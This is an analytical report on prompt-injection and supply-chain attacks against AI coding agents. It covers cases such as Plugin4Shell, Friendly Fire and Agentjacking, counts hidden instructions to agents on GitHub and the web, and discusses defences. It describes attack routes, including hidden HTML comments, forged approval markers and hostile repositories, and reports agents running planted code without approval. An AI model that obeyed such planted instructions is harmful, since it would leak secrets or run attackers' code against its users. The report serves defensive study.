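Anthropic therefore took less than three weeks, and OpenAI took at most about ten. The only reply Sakis found from GitHub was that its platform blocks the attack. As Sakis notes, that doesn't help when Copilot installs a plugin from outside GitHub, which Microsoft allows.

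Anthropic and OpenAI were the two vendors that fixed the flaw, but Anthropic's release notes did not mention the fix and OpenAI's gave it a single line. According to Digital Matters, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory by September 18, and the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier that companies use to track known vulnerabilities. Most individual users probably got the fixes anyway, because Claude Code and Codex update themselves. But companies that keep their tools at a tested version had little indication that this update was important.

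Sakis, citing The Register, reports that no known attack has used the flaw. This is only partly reassuring, because a victim's agent would have shown the plugin as correctly installed.

### How far a swapped plugin could have spread

AIR Security says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable. It is believable that millions of people run the four programs, but an attacker could reach only those who had installed a particular plugin, and in most cases only if its author stored it outside GitHub. Nobody has published a count of such plugins. AIR Security also sells its own plugin marketplace, which it says the flaw did not affect, so it has a reason to stress the danger of other marketplaces.

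The company's earlier research gives a better idea of scale. In a project called SkillJacking, it reported that 925 skills already in use were open to takeover through the repositories behind them, and that this affected 134,000 agents:

134,000 ÷ 925 ≈ 145 agents per skill

The typical skill probably had fewer downloads, because downloads are concentrated in popular skills. To carry out a mass attack this way, an attacker would have to take over a very popular plugin or many less popular ones.

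The number of affected products overstates how much a shared flaw extends an attack's reach. In the JetBrains survey, Claude Code's share was 39% of developers. The shares for Claude Code, Copilot and Codex add up to 76%, with some developers counted more than once. Leaving aside Gemini CLI, an attack that worked on all three could therefore in theory have reached at most 76% of developers, about twice as many as one that worked only on Claude Code.

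Some plugins had no pin. In August, the business software company Red Hat (2026) warned about Claude Code plugins whose updates are not verified. Anyone who reinstalls such a plugin gets whatever code its repository holds at that moment, so an attacker who controls the repository doesn't need Plugin4Shell.

### Why rival agents have the same flaws

Competing coding agents share many components, including Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) covers GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws that Manifold Security found in seven agents. The agents ran Git in the background to see what had changed in a project, and settings inside a hostile project could make Git run the attacker's command outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval request. Manifold stresses that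 the flaw is "not in the model, or in anything new".

GitSpawn would be a poor method for a mass attack because the usual way of copying a project from GitHub leaves the hostile settings behind. They survive if someone shares the project as an archive or on a USB stick. Its history is more worrying. OpenAI published three CVEs for the same kind of flaw in Codex and credited three unrelated research groups, which suggests that attackers could find such flaws too. Anthropic changed Claude Code's startup in November 2025 to close one version of the problem, but Manifold found the same behaviour again in a June 2026 release. When Manifold retested on September 1, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and a second feature of Claude Code were still vulnerable.

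Agents can also inherit flaws from the code they are built on. In autumn 2025, the security company AISLE found a flaw in Microsoft's editor VS Code that let an attacker run commands after a single click. Cursor had the same flaw because it is built on VS Code, and in 2026 the flaw turned up in Google's Antigravity. The researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months looking for such problems and reported more than 30 flaws in over ten products, according to BeyondMachines. Every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable, because the attacks used features of the underlying editors.

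ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Wiz found the same flaw, which it named GhostApproval, in six coding assistants. The flaw came from a decades-old Unix feature. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it high-severity or critical and fixed it, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. The Hacker News' *GuardFall Exposes Open-Source AI Coding Agents to Decades-Old Shell Injection Risks* (2026) reports that a similarly old trick got past the safety checks of ten of the eleven open-source agents that the company Adversa AI tested.

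These examples probably exaggerate how often rivals share a flaw, because a flaw in one product gets only a line in its release notes, without the name and press coverage that a flaw in four famous products gets. Marzouk and Adversa provide somewhat better evidence because they reported how many products they tested, but both started with techniques they expected to work widely.

### Friendly Fire: one injection, two vendors

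Agents may also share weaknesses in their models, so the same prompt injection can work on more than one product. On July 8, 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large AI companies, published Friendly Fire, a study by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf. They planted text and a hostile program in a copy of an open-source Python library, then asked coding agents to test the library's security. The agents ran the hostile program on the machine without asking the user.

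Milanov and Khlaaf tested Claude Code with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex with GPT-5.5. They had written the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 noticed something wrong with the files but ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained a prompt injection, neither model found it.

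The study shows that one attack can work on four models from two companies. It reports repeated successes but no success rate. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then.

The attack also worked only when the user asked the agent to examine someone else's code and the agent was in Claude Code's auto mode or the Codex equivalent, auto-review. Both modes were optional when the study appeared. *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026), an article for Codex users, argues that Codex's default settings block the attack. This doesn't contradict the study, which had auto-review switched on. But the need for auto mode limited the attack on Claude Code much less once that mode started to become the default in August.

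The Hacker News (2026) found no reports of the attack in real use, but a poisoned release of a popular package could reach many agents at once. Milanov and Khlaaf point out that some companies have agents automatically check package updates for signs of a supply-chain attack. Those agents would open the poisoned release without human supervision because it was new.

### Should agents inspect untrusted code?

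Milanov and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, advise against letting any agent take in untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. They don't think human approval solves the problem, because people tire of approving requests and may not recognise a dangerous one. They don't fully trust sandboxes either, and cite two flaws reported in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. They believe that no change to the models can remove the weakness to prompt injection, and they urge governments to reconsider plans to use such agents for cyber defence.

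The claim about models goes further than a test of four can support. Pant and colleagues' proof rules out a guarantee that a model will never confuse instructions with data, but it allows for a very low failure rate. Even an imperfect sandbox is worth having, because the attacker needs a second flaw to escape it.

Using an agent to review a library adds a danger for companies that check code before running it. An attacker who can alter a popular library can already put ordinary malware in it, so the agent adds little danger for people who install packages unchecked. But a person can review a file safely, because reading it doesn't run it. In Friendly Fire, the infection happened during the agent's review, so even the most careful companies could be victims.

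The advice would also be hard to follow, because most programming with agents involves code that other people wrote, and an agent that cannot run anything is much less useful. A realistic compromise is to give the reviewing agent a disposable machine with nothing on it worth stealing.

Checking the repository for malware first would not always help. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration with Claude Code by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme. The repository looked clean, yet it could expose the agent to prompt injection and give an attacker control of the developer's machine. The demonstration used only one product, so it provides little evidence of how widely agents share the problem.

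### What vendors count as a flaw

Milanov and Khlaaf told Anthropic and OpenAI about Friendly Fire, but it falls outside both companies' security disclosure policies. Attacks can reach further when no vendor accepts responsibility for a problem, because it can stay unfixed in every product at once.

Vendors often respond to reports of these flaws by pointing to the user's consent. In May 2026, Adversa demonstrated an attack it called TrustFall, in which a hostile project could run code through Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot's command-line version after one click. In Claude Code, this kind of attack requires the user to confirm that they trust the project's folder. Kwon's *It's not a bug, it's spec* describes a related attack in which a prompt injection changes the settings that connect an editor to outside tools. Kwon reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined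 to issue CVEs for their own products because the change requires the user's explicit permission. Kwon argues that in practice the user gave this permission by installing the editor.

Vendors can reasonably say that the user agreed. Developers run code from projects they trust all the time, and no editor can protect someone who trusts the wrong project. But consent is a weak safeguard when people click through most requests, as the testers in Anthropic's own experiment did, and most users will probably agree to the next attack too.

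Sometimes the dispute involves a company that doesn't make agents. In an attack called Agentjacking, the security company Tenet planted a fake report in Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. Agents such as Claude Code and Cursor that read the report ran Tenet's code 85% of the time. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry declined to fix the cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and instead added a filter for one piece of text. Sentry's position is understandable, since error reports have to contain text from outside and Sentry doesn't control what an agent does with it. But the attack remains possible with any agent that reads such reports and follows instructions in them.

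### Where variety still helps

Differences between products do stop some attacks. Milanov and Khlaaf mention that the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, planted an instruction telling agents to delete code. Claude Code detected it and stopped, but some other agents did not. In Adversa's GuardFall test of eleven agents, Continue resisted an attack that worked on the other ten.

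Vendors also fix their products at different speeds, so a shared flaw affects all of them only until the first fix. All four agents were vulnerable to Plugin4Shell in May. Claude Code and Codex had fixes by the time AIR Security published the details in September, so an attacker who learned of the flaw from that report could no longer use it against most users of those two agents.

Variety among agents gives much less protection to the people who install a popular package, because an attacker needs to fool only the agent that its maintainers use. That agent is often easy to identify, since a project's automation files on GitHub are usually public. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Novee presented flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single GitHub issue from a stranger could compromise a project's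 automated workflows, as apparently happened to Cline.

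## Hidden instructions to agents on GitHub

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) made the first large count of hidden text addressed to AI agents on GitHub. They found 43 attacks in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, and four more on the front pages of two million projects. Such attacks are rare, but more than half of the 43 were addressed to a particular agent that the project's maintainers ran.

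The count covers only text that GitHub hides from human readers, so it would not have included the hostile issue at Cline, whose instructions were in the visible title.

### How the researchers counted

People write issues and pull requests on GitHub in a simple markup language. They can mark a passage as an HTML comment, which GitHub leaves out of the page it displays. Most agents receive the raw text, which includes the comment, so a maintainer's agent can read text in a bug report that the maintainer doesn't see.

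Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created between June 1 and September 30, 2026, about 95.1 million in all. They added roughly 47.6 million older items and comments from GH Archive, the public log that Bargury used to investigate the Cline attack. In August 2026, the archive held only about 2% of the issues that the researchers had collected themselves. All the comments in the study come from this incomplete archive, so the absence of attacks in them is weak evidence that there are none in GitHub comments generally.

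A program found hidden text in 4.9 million items, or 3.4% of the total. Most of the text was harmless, such as notes to human editors. A fast language model picked out 34,448 items that might address an agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141 of those.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, searching a month of data for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injections. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false. The false matches included 53 cases of ordinary English, 29 security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 tests of software that detects or removes injections. Keyword search works poorly on GitHub because programmers there often discuss prompt injection, and it also misses attacks in other wording or other languages.

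A different error came from templates, the forms that many projects give contributors to fill in, with guidance in HTML comments. GitHub copies the whole form into each new issue or pull request, so if the form has a hidden note asking agents to identify themselves, every contributor appears to have hidden an instruction. The researchers compared the 13,141 items with every version of the projects' templates since August 2025. In 7,890 items (60%), all the hidden text came from a template.

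People then reviewed each of the remaining 5,251 items and accepted 2,281 as hidden text for AI agents. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed on only 32. They found 11 more attacks among items the model had put in a less serious category.

These false alarms did not inflate the count, because a person checked every one. Missed attacks are a bigger problem, because nobody reviewed the millions of items that the models discarded. A model that misclassified 11 of the 43 known attacks may well have discarded others, so 43 is a minimum even for hidden text.

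### Most of the text was not hostile

| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacks | 43 | 2% |

The total is about 16 findings per million items, close to the 13 per million web pages that *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) measured.

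Much of the steering text is mundane. Forty-three of those findings are requests for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. The restrictions often reserve part of a form for a person to complete. A few are traps, such as an instruction for automated contributors to add robot emojis to the title, which lets maintainers see who used an agent.

Nakibly and Babo classed a text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's or project's interests. The author's identity and tone are not enough to classify a text. A maintainer may tell the project's own triage agent to skip a check, but the same instruction from a stranger is an attack.

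### Who the 43 attacks were aimed at

Nineteen of the attacks tried to steal credentials or other secrets from the agent. Sixteen tried to make it do a side job for the attacker, and eight tried to forge its decision, for example by getting a triage agent to approve an issue it was supposed to screen.

Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests. Seventeen addressed a triage agent, five an agent in an automated build or test job, and two a code reviewer. The other 19 addressed any agent that read them. Nine attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied the project's automation files.

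Nineteen attacks targeted projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic, including four on Google's Gemini CLI. These companies adopted AI triage early and publicly, and some of the targeted projects offer rewards for finding flaws.

Some of the 43 are less alarming than the word "attack" suggests. One account posted the same bait in eleven of its own little-known repositories, asking any agent that worked on the issue to star its projects and follow it. Six other attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo still count these six because the services can receive real secrets, which seems right, since a project can't tell a researcher from a thief at that point. Without both groups, though, 26 attacks remain:

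142.7 million ÷ 43 ≈ 3.3 million items per attack

142.7 million ÷ 26 ≈ 5.5 million items per attack

The attacks came from established accounts. Those that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years when they posted the attack. This would fit bug hunters, like the one Bargury suspected in the Cline case, but also criminals who use older accounts to avoid suspicion.

Neither rate is a good estimate of the risk to any one project, because attackers don't choose issues at random. Excluding the eleven bait issues, 19 of the remaining 32 attacks targeted the six companies. A famous project with a public triage agent should expect several such attacks a year, while the maintainer of a hobby project will probably never see one.

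On November 10, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Of the eight that had disappeared, seven were bait issues that their author had removed, and only one had been deleted by the project it targeted. Closing an issue does not delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read it.

### Four READMEs in two million

A README is the file that GitHub displays on a project's front page. The project's maintainers write it, usually to explain what the software does and how to install it. Of the things the study covers, a README is the closest to a popular download, because a developer who wants to use a library may have an agent read it first. A hostile README in a popular project could therefore reach many people's agents directly, whereas a hostile issue mostly reaches the project's own agents.

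Nakibly and Babo collected the READMEs of the two million GitHub projects with the most stars in June 2026. They looked for invisible characters, white text and hidden page elements as well as HTML comments, because other websites also display READMEs and sometimes have different rules about what to hide. They found hidden text in 102,355 READMEs (5.1%), but only 107 had hidden text addressed to AI agents. This text steered what agents wrote or did in 80 projects, restricted agents in 23, and was an attack in four.

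Those four READMEs contain only two different attacks, since each attack also appears in a renamed copy of its project. In one, the project's lead developer tells agents to buy a cryptocurrency token. In the other, the author tells coding agents to carry out a long installation and training process without asking the user to confirm. The author may just have wanted a smooth setup, but an agent that obeyed would skip a check that its user relied on.

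So in June 2026 an agent could have read thousands of READMEs from well-known projects with almost no chance of encountering a hidden attack. One likely reason is that an outsider can't change a README unless the maintainers approve the change or the outsider controls an account that can edit it. An attacker with control of such an account would usually gain more by putting malware in the software itself.

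The researchers also wanted to know whether attackers preferred obscure projects. They checked 250,000 READMEs from repositories that people had created in one week of October, with no minimum number of stars, and found no attacks. They conclude that attackers do not operate there, but the sample is too small to show this. Among the two million starred projects, the rate was one in 500,000. At the same rate, the expected number of attacks in the new sample would be

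250,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.5

Finding none is therefore unsurprising. By a standard rule of thumb, if a sample of 250,000 contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 250,000, or about one in 83,000. That would be six times the rate among the starred projects.

There is a bigger gap in the evidence on popular projects, because the researchers looked at each README once. Attacks on popular software often last only hours, as at Cline and LiteLLM. Suppose an attacker took over a popular project once in a year and changed its README for eight hours. A single check at a random moment that year would have about one chance in 1,100 of catching it:

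8 hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1 ÷ 1,100

The study did not search other parts of a project that an agent might read, including code, documentation and the instruction files that agents load automatically. It also did not search packages on npm or PyPI, or skills on ClawHub. A project with a clean README can still be unsafe. In the Mozilla demonstration that eWeek describes, the hostile command arrived from outside the repository while the agent was setting up the project.

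The README count is good evidence that maintainers seldom hide attacks on their visitors' agents. It is much weaker evidence about the damage an outsider could do by taking over a popular project, because that would depend on how many agents read the altered README before someone restored it.

### Replaying the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo also tested whether the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests might work. They used three models from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra). Each model played the kind of agent the attack addressed, with tools to run commands, read files, add labels and post comments. The tools were fake, so the researchers could record each request without carrying it out. They also gave the models the same items with the hidden text removed, and counted an action as obedience only if the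 model took it with the hidden text but not without it.

Four of the five models never carried out an injected instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, did so in 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), though only partly in one of them. The 8 comprised 4 of the 8 attempts to forge a decision and 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets.

Luna failed eight times, seven of them as a triage agent. Triage agents were the target of 17 attacks, so its failure rate in that role was 41%, more than twice its overall rate. The 41% is rough because several of the attacks resemble each other. It is still more relevant than the overall rate, because a triage agent runs on every new issue and a project has good reason to choose a small, cheap model for it.

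The larger Claude models often gave no answer, Opus in 22 of the 43 cases and Sonnet in 16. This stops the attack but leaves the report unsorted, which might be enough for someone who only wanted to disrupt a project's triage. Some of these refusals were unrelated to the hidden text, since Opus still gave no answer in six cases and Sonnet in four with the text removed. Sonnet and Haiku also pointed out the injection in many cases, often while completing the real task.

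The perfect scores do not show that the four models are immune. Each model had only one try at each attack. If a model obeyed 5% of such attacks, and the results were independent, it would still have a fair chance of passing all 43:

0.95⁴³ ≈ 11%

A real attacker could also adjust the wording after each failure. The researchers judged multi-step attacks by their first step alone. They wrote their own short instructions for the test agents, while the real projects had different instructions and perhaps better or worse defences. All the test agents had the same four tools, which may have weakened attacks written for a particular project's setup. The real targets may also use older or smaller models than those tested.

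*GitInject* avoids some of these problems by running agents in actual GitHub workflows, inside temporary repositories. But its attacks were chosen for the study, while the 43 came from people trying to affect somebody's agent. Neither study shows whether any of the 43 worked on its real target. The replay suggests that a few might have, if the target used a small model and gave it enough permissions.

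### What grew between June and September

The share of new issues and pull requests with hidden text for agents more than doubled in four months.

| Month in 2026 | New issues and pull requests | Coordination | Steering or restricting | Attacks | Findings per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 million | 35 | 83 | 15 | 7.0 |
| July | 22.0 million | 84 | 113 | 5 | 9.2 |
| August | 24.8 million | 86 | 270 | 8 | 14.7 |
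| September | 29.4 million | 297 | 151 | 4 | 15.4 |

The growth between June and September came from projects coordinating their own agents. Without that category, the rate was 5.2 per million in June and 5.3 in September, although it was higher in August. Attacks show no clear trend. Eleven of the 15 attacks in June were the bait issues that one account posted on a single day. Excluding those, there were four attacks in June, five in July, eight in August and four in September. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest change, but attackers who hide text do not seem to have become much more active over the summer.

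GitHub itself was growing quickly in the same period. New public issues and pull requests rose 55% between June and September. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), describes record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of one or more commits). *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports 17.9 billion pushes for the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. September alone had 7.38 billion commits, over five times as many as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026).

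EconoTimes reports that the share of GitHub pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September, when there were 110 million pull requests in total. Amplifying found an agent's mark in only 22.2% of public pull requests in November. The difference is probably due in part to GitHub's totals generally including private projects.

The study leaves out much of GitHub. If the 110 million pull requests were about 40% of the total, there were around 275 million in September, nine times the number of public issues and pull requests that the researchers collected that month. This omission matters less for attacks by strangers, because they can't file issues in private projects.

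As activity on GitHub grows, agents have more text to read and maintainers have more reason to let them read it. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) acknowledges that the rapid rise in contributions has strained several communities, and mentions a new feature that lets projects limit pull requests. A volunteer who can't keep up with bug reports may well prefer having an agent triage them to limiting contributions.

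### Hidden markers that a stranger could imitate

The 1,519 coordination messages came from 178 projects. Some of these projects run several agents at once and need a way to stop two agents from doing the same job. In one system, an agent that wants to work on an issue posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. Whichever agent posted first gets the job. Other messages record a task's progress or contain instructions for the next agent.

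Project insiders wrote 94% of these messages, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%. But the markers are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can copy one. If the software reading a marker doesn't check who wrote it, a stranger can pose as one of the project's agents.

The most sensitive markers are 47 messages in ten projects that record that a change has been approved, that it is ready to merge, or that someone has bypassed a check. A forged approval could let a stranger's code into the project. The attacker might not have to fool a model, because ordinary scripts read about a third of all coordination markers, and a script that doesn't check the author would always accept an accurate copy.

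For now this is a possibility. Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the projects check authorship, and they found no attack that copied a real marker. One attacker did post a fake internal note to a Microsoft project's triage agent, but it used an invented format.

Such an attack would affect few people today. The median repository with coordination markers had one star, and 130 of the 168 that still existed had fewer than ten. Most are new projects about AI agents, and five of them account for 56% of the messages. The danger would be much greater if popular projects copied the practice without adding author checks. The number of projects using such markers in new issues and pull requests rose from 11 in June to 69 in September. The study could only sample comments, which contained nearly half of the markers it found.

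### Limiting privileges and filtering text

Nakibly and Babo advise projects to keep secrets away from agents that read issues, and to limit those agents' write access to what the task requires. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read them and add labels, but it doesn't need to run commands or change code. Nakibly and Babo also warn against letting a model's verdict alone satisfy a security check, because the text the model read may have influenced that verdict.

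*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many projects this concerns. It examined nearly 197,000 active GitHub repositories with at least 300 commits each and found that 4,598 had automated workflows involving coding agents in their latest versions. Of the 9,265 such workflows, 34.4%, or about 3,200, appeared to do triage.

Most workflows were more careful than Cline's about who could start the agent. Among those triggered by an issue or comment, 85% restricted who could trigger them. But only 19% stated what the agent's access token was allowed to do. The rest rely on the repository's default settings, which may grant narrow or broad permissions. Ogenrwot and colleagues warn that their labels are approximate. Restricting who can start the agent also doesn't control what it reads, since a trusted maintainer may start it on a stranger's bug report.

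*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* examined the ten most widely used ready-made components for running agents and found that only Anthropic's and OpenAI's had explicit controls over who could start the agent. Anthropic's accounted for 5,212 of the 7,258 uses of the ten, so most of these workflows at least have such controls available.

Filtering is the other defence. GitHub's *Application card* says that the Copilot cloud agent responds only to people who can change the project's code, and that it filters out hidden characters. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the filter removes HTML comments. In the replay, removing HTML comments stopped all eight successful attacks. But the researchers had selected those attacks because they were hidden in HTML comments, so the result was almost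 guaranteed and doesn't show that the filter would stop an attacker who knew about it.

Removing every hidden comment would also disable projects' own markers and their notices to contributors' agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend that projects remove hidden text written by outsiders and keep what their own members and bots write. For granting permission, they prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label, to a hidden marker.

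GitHub already offers a stricter version of this in its tool for building agent workflows. The tool checks who wrote an issue or comment and can withhold the whole item from the agent. According to GitHub, the default setting in public projects lets through little besides what owners, members and collaborators write. GitHub's *Example* pairs this filter with a list of the changes an agent may make, and the tool blocks any other change.

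Filtering by author works least well for triage, because a triage agent's job is to read what strangers write. For community triage, GitHub suggests a lower setting that admits past contributors but still excludes newcomers, though bug reports often come from newcomers. A project that wants its agent to read every report has to choose the lowest setting, and GitHub advises such projects to review the agent's output before applying it.

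An attacker can get around a filter for hidden text by putting the instructions in visible text, as happened at Cline. A maintainer might notice them, but a triage agent usually reads an issue as soon as someone opens it, so a project that filters hidden text still needs to restrict the agent's permissions.

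## Hidden instructions to agents on the open web

Any agent that browses the web can read an instruction hidden in a public page, whereas one hidden in a GitHub issue mostly reaches agents working on that project. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 12,000 instructions to AI systems, most of them meant to disrupt or turn away automated visitors. Scammers have also started planting instructions for agents to send money, though the researchers who found these instructions identified no victims.

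### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues used Common Crawl, a public archive of automatically collected web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition, which covered 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They got 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, often in groups of similar cases, and confirmed 12,075 as prompt injections, on 9,676 pages.

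The study's headline total is higher, at 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The other 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, services that scan internet-connected servers directly. The researchers asked these services only for servers that matched a known phrase, so this part of the data can't show how common such text is. Common Crawl can:

12,075 ÷ 1,200 million ≈ 10 instances per million pages

The figure of 13 per million comes from dividing the combined total by 1.2 billion, so it is slightly too high. Only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts, about one in 87,000, had any confirmed instance.

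Far fewer people wrote these texts than the totals suggest. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 instances into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the total. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, tells the model to output random numbers. Five of the ten most common templates appear on only one or two hosts each but make up 28% of all instances. Another appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all the hosts in the combined data. Almost the same number of hosts use one unusual header (information sent with a page that browsers don't display), so a single company or piece of server software may be responsible for the template on all 1,018 hosts.

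Site operators placed 81% of the hidden instructions found in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that outsiders submit to a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 instances, about 2%, were in comments and other user posts, which are the easiest way for a stranger to put text on a popular site. Hidden instructions were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, although some popular job and shopping sites had high rates.

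### How many of them are attacks

| Purpose | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a site, product or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing information | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one text can have several purposes.

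Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but 8,469 of those 8,894 instances are only meant to make the model produce rubbish. A site owner who does this on their own pages is probably trying to frustrate scrapers, programs that copy content in bulk. The protective texts are instructions to AI systems not to reuse a biography or train on an article, for example. The detecting ones are often instructions to include a telltale word in the answer, so that a forum or employer can spot automated submissions.

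If an attack means trying to steal information or run a harmful command, the study found at most 170 attacks, made up of 13 attempted thefts and 157 attempts to inject commands. That is 1.1% of the 15,387 instances, close to the 2% on GitHub. Counting all promotional texts, such as demands for positive reviews, as attacks raises the share to at most 11%. Some of the harmful commands may be site owners' revenge on scrapers, and some of the 2,632 unclear texts may be attacks. Either way, most of the instances come from a dispute between websites and the companies that collect their content.

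### Why page format affected obedience

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models would follow the injected instructions. They picked 100 different injected texts and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| What the model received | Obeyed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
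| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

About 87% of the instances in the study were invisible to human visitors. Some were in headers or comments, and others were in white text on a white background or in letters one pixel high. A page's code shows that the author hid the text, which is a reason to distrust it. Converting the page to plain text removes that clue, so the hidden instruction looks like any other sentence.

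Many runs in the right-hand column failed because the page was too long for the model. Khodayari and colleagues warn that these failures make the longer formats look safer than they are, but the failures account for little of the gap. Excluding the failed runs raises the rate for HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%.

The three small models followed the hidden instructions most often, in 8% of their plain-text runs (about 24 out of 300). The rate for the other groups was between 2.4% and 3.4%. The true risk from plain text may be somewhat higher, because the conversion normally discards headers and comments, so some of the 100 instructions may never have reached the model.

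Across all formats, the models followed the injected instructions in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%). In six of those 81 runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it, for instance by switching to German. The models had no tools and could only write a different summary, so the test can't show whether an agent would have sent money or deleted files. Companies have also released stronger models since then. The results suggest a simple defence, which is to remove invisible text before converting a page to plain text.

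### Google's search and the 32% rise

In April 2026, Google published its own search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each hold two to three billion pages. It looked for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and then had people check the results.

Google found many harmless pranks, along with instructions on how to summarise a page and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. One site lured agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number of texts were written to steal data, and some to make an agent delete its user's files. Most authors seemed to be individual site owners running experiments or playing jokes. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

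The injections found were unsophisticated partly because the search relied on well-known phrases, which a skilled attacker has good reason to avoid. The same problem affects Khodayari and colleagues' finding that 99% of injections openly try to replace the model's task, since many of their search phrases were orders to do that.

Google also repeated its search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious text in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it did not publish the number of cases. A rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, while a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would almost certainly be a real change in the archive. Even then, one site owner could cause much of the rise by adding a template to every page, as the study by Khodayari and colleagues shows. Google also does not say whether it adjusted for the different sizes of the monthly editions.

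If the rise is real and continues at the same pace, the amount of malicious text will triple in a year:

1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0

That would be fast growth, but two dates are not enough to establish a trend. Even if the number of attacks tripled from the 170 that Khodayari and colleagues found, there would still be only about 500 on more than a billion pages.

News coverage made the rise sound more certain. SecurityWeek reported a 32% increase in injection attempts, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* called Google's "uptick" a "sharp uptick". The rise is at most good evidence of growing interest, because Google counted text on pages and had no data on how many agents followed it.

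### From planted text to a successful attack

Security companies have described individual malicious pages in more detail. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten sites that the security company Forcepoint found. One tried to make agents send $5,000 through PayPal, and another asked for a donation through a payment link. Others tried to delete files, obtain a secret key or send visitors to a particular site.

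Several of the ten seem less threatening when read closely. One was a request for a poem about corn, and another was a request for AI summaries to credit the site's author and mention cows. The request for a secret key also included the word "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking competition, so it may have been part of a game.

Sewani thinks similar wording across sites points to organised tooling. Copying is a simpler explanation, because anyone can copy a famous injection phrase from an article into a page. Khodayari and colleagues found much more repetition and still saw no evidence of coordination. Sewani also writes that every case ends with an agent carrying out an action, but does not identify any agent that did so. Forcepoint sells protection against such pages.

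Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, has a clearer example of criminal intent. A scam page selling "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but acknowledges that it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use. Because defenders can rarely see whether an injection worked, Unit 42 rates each one's severity by what the attacker wanted. A "critical" rating may therefore mean only that someone wrote an instruction for an agent to delete a database.

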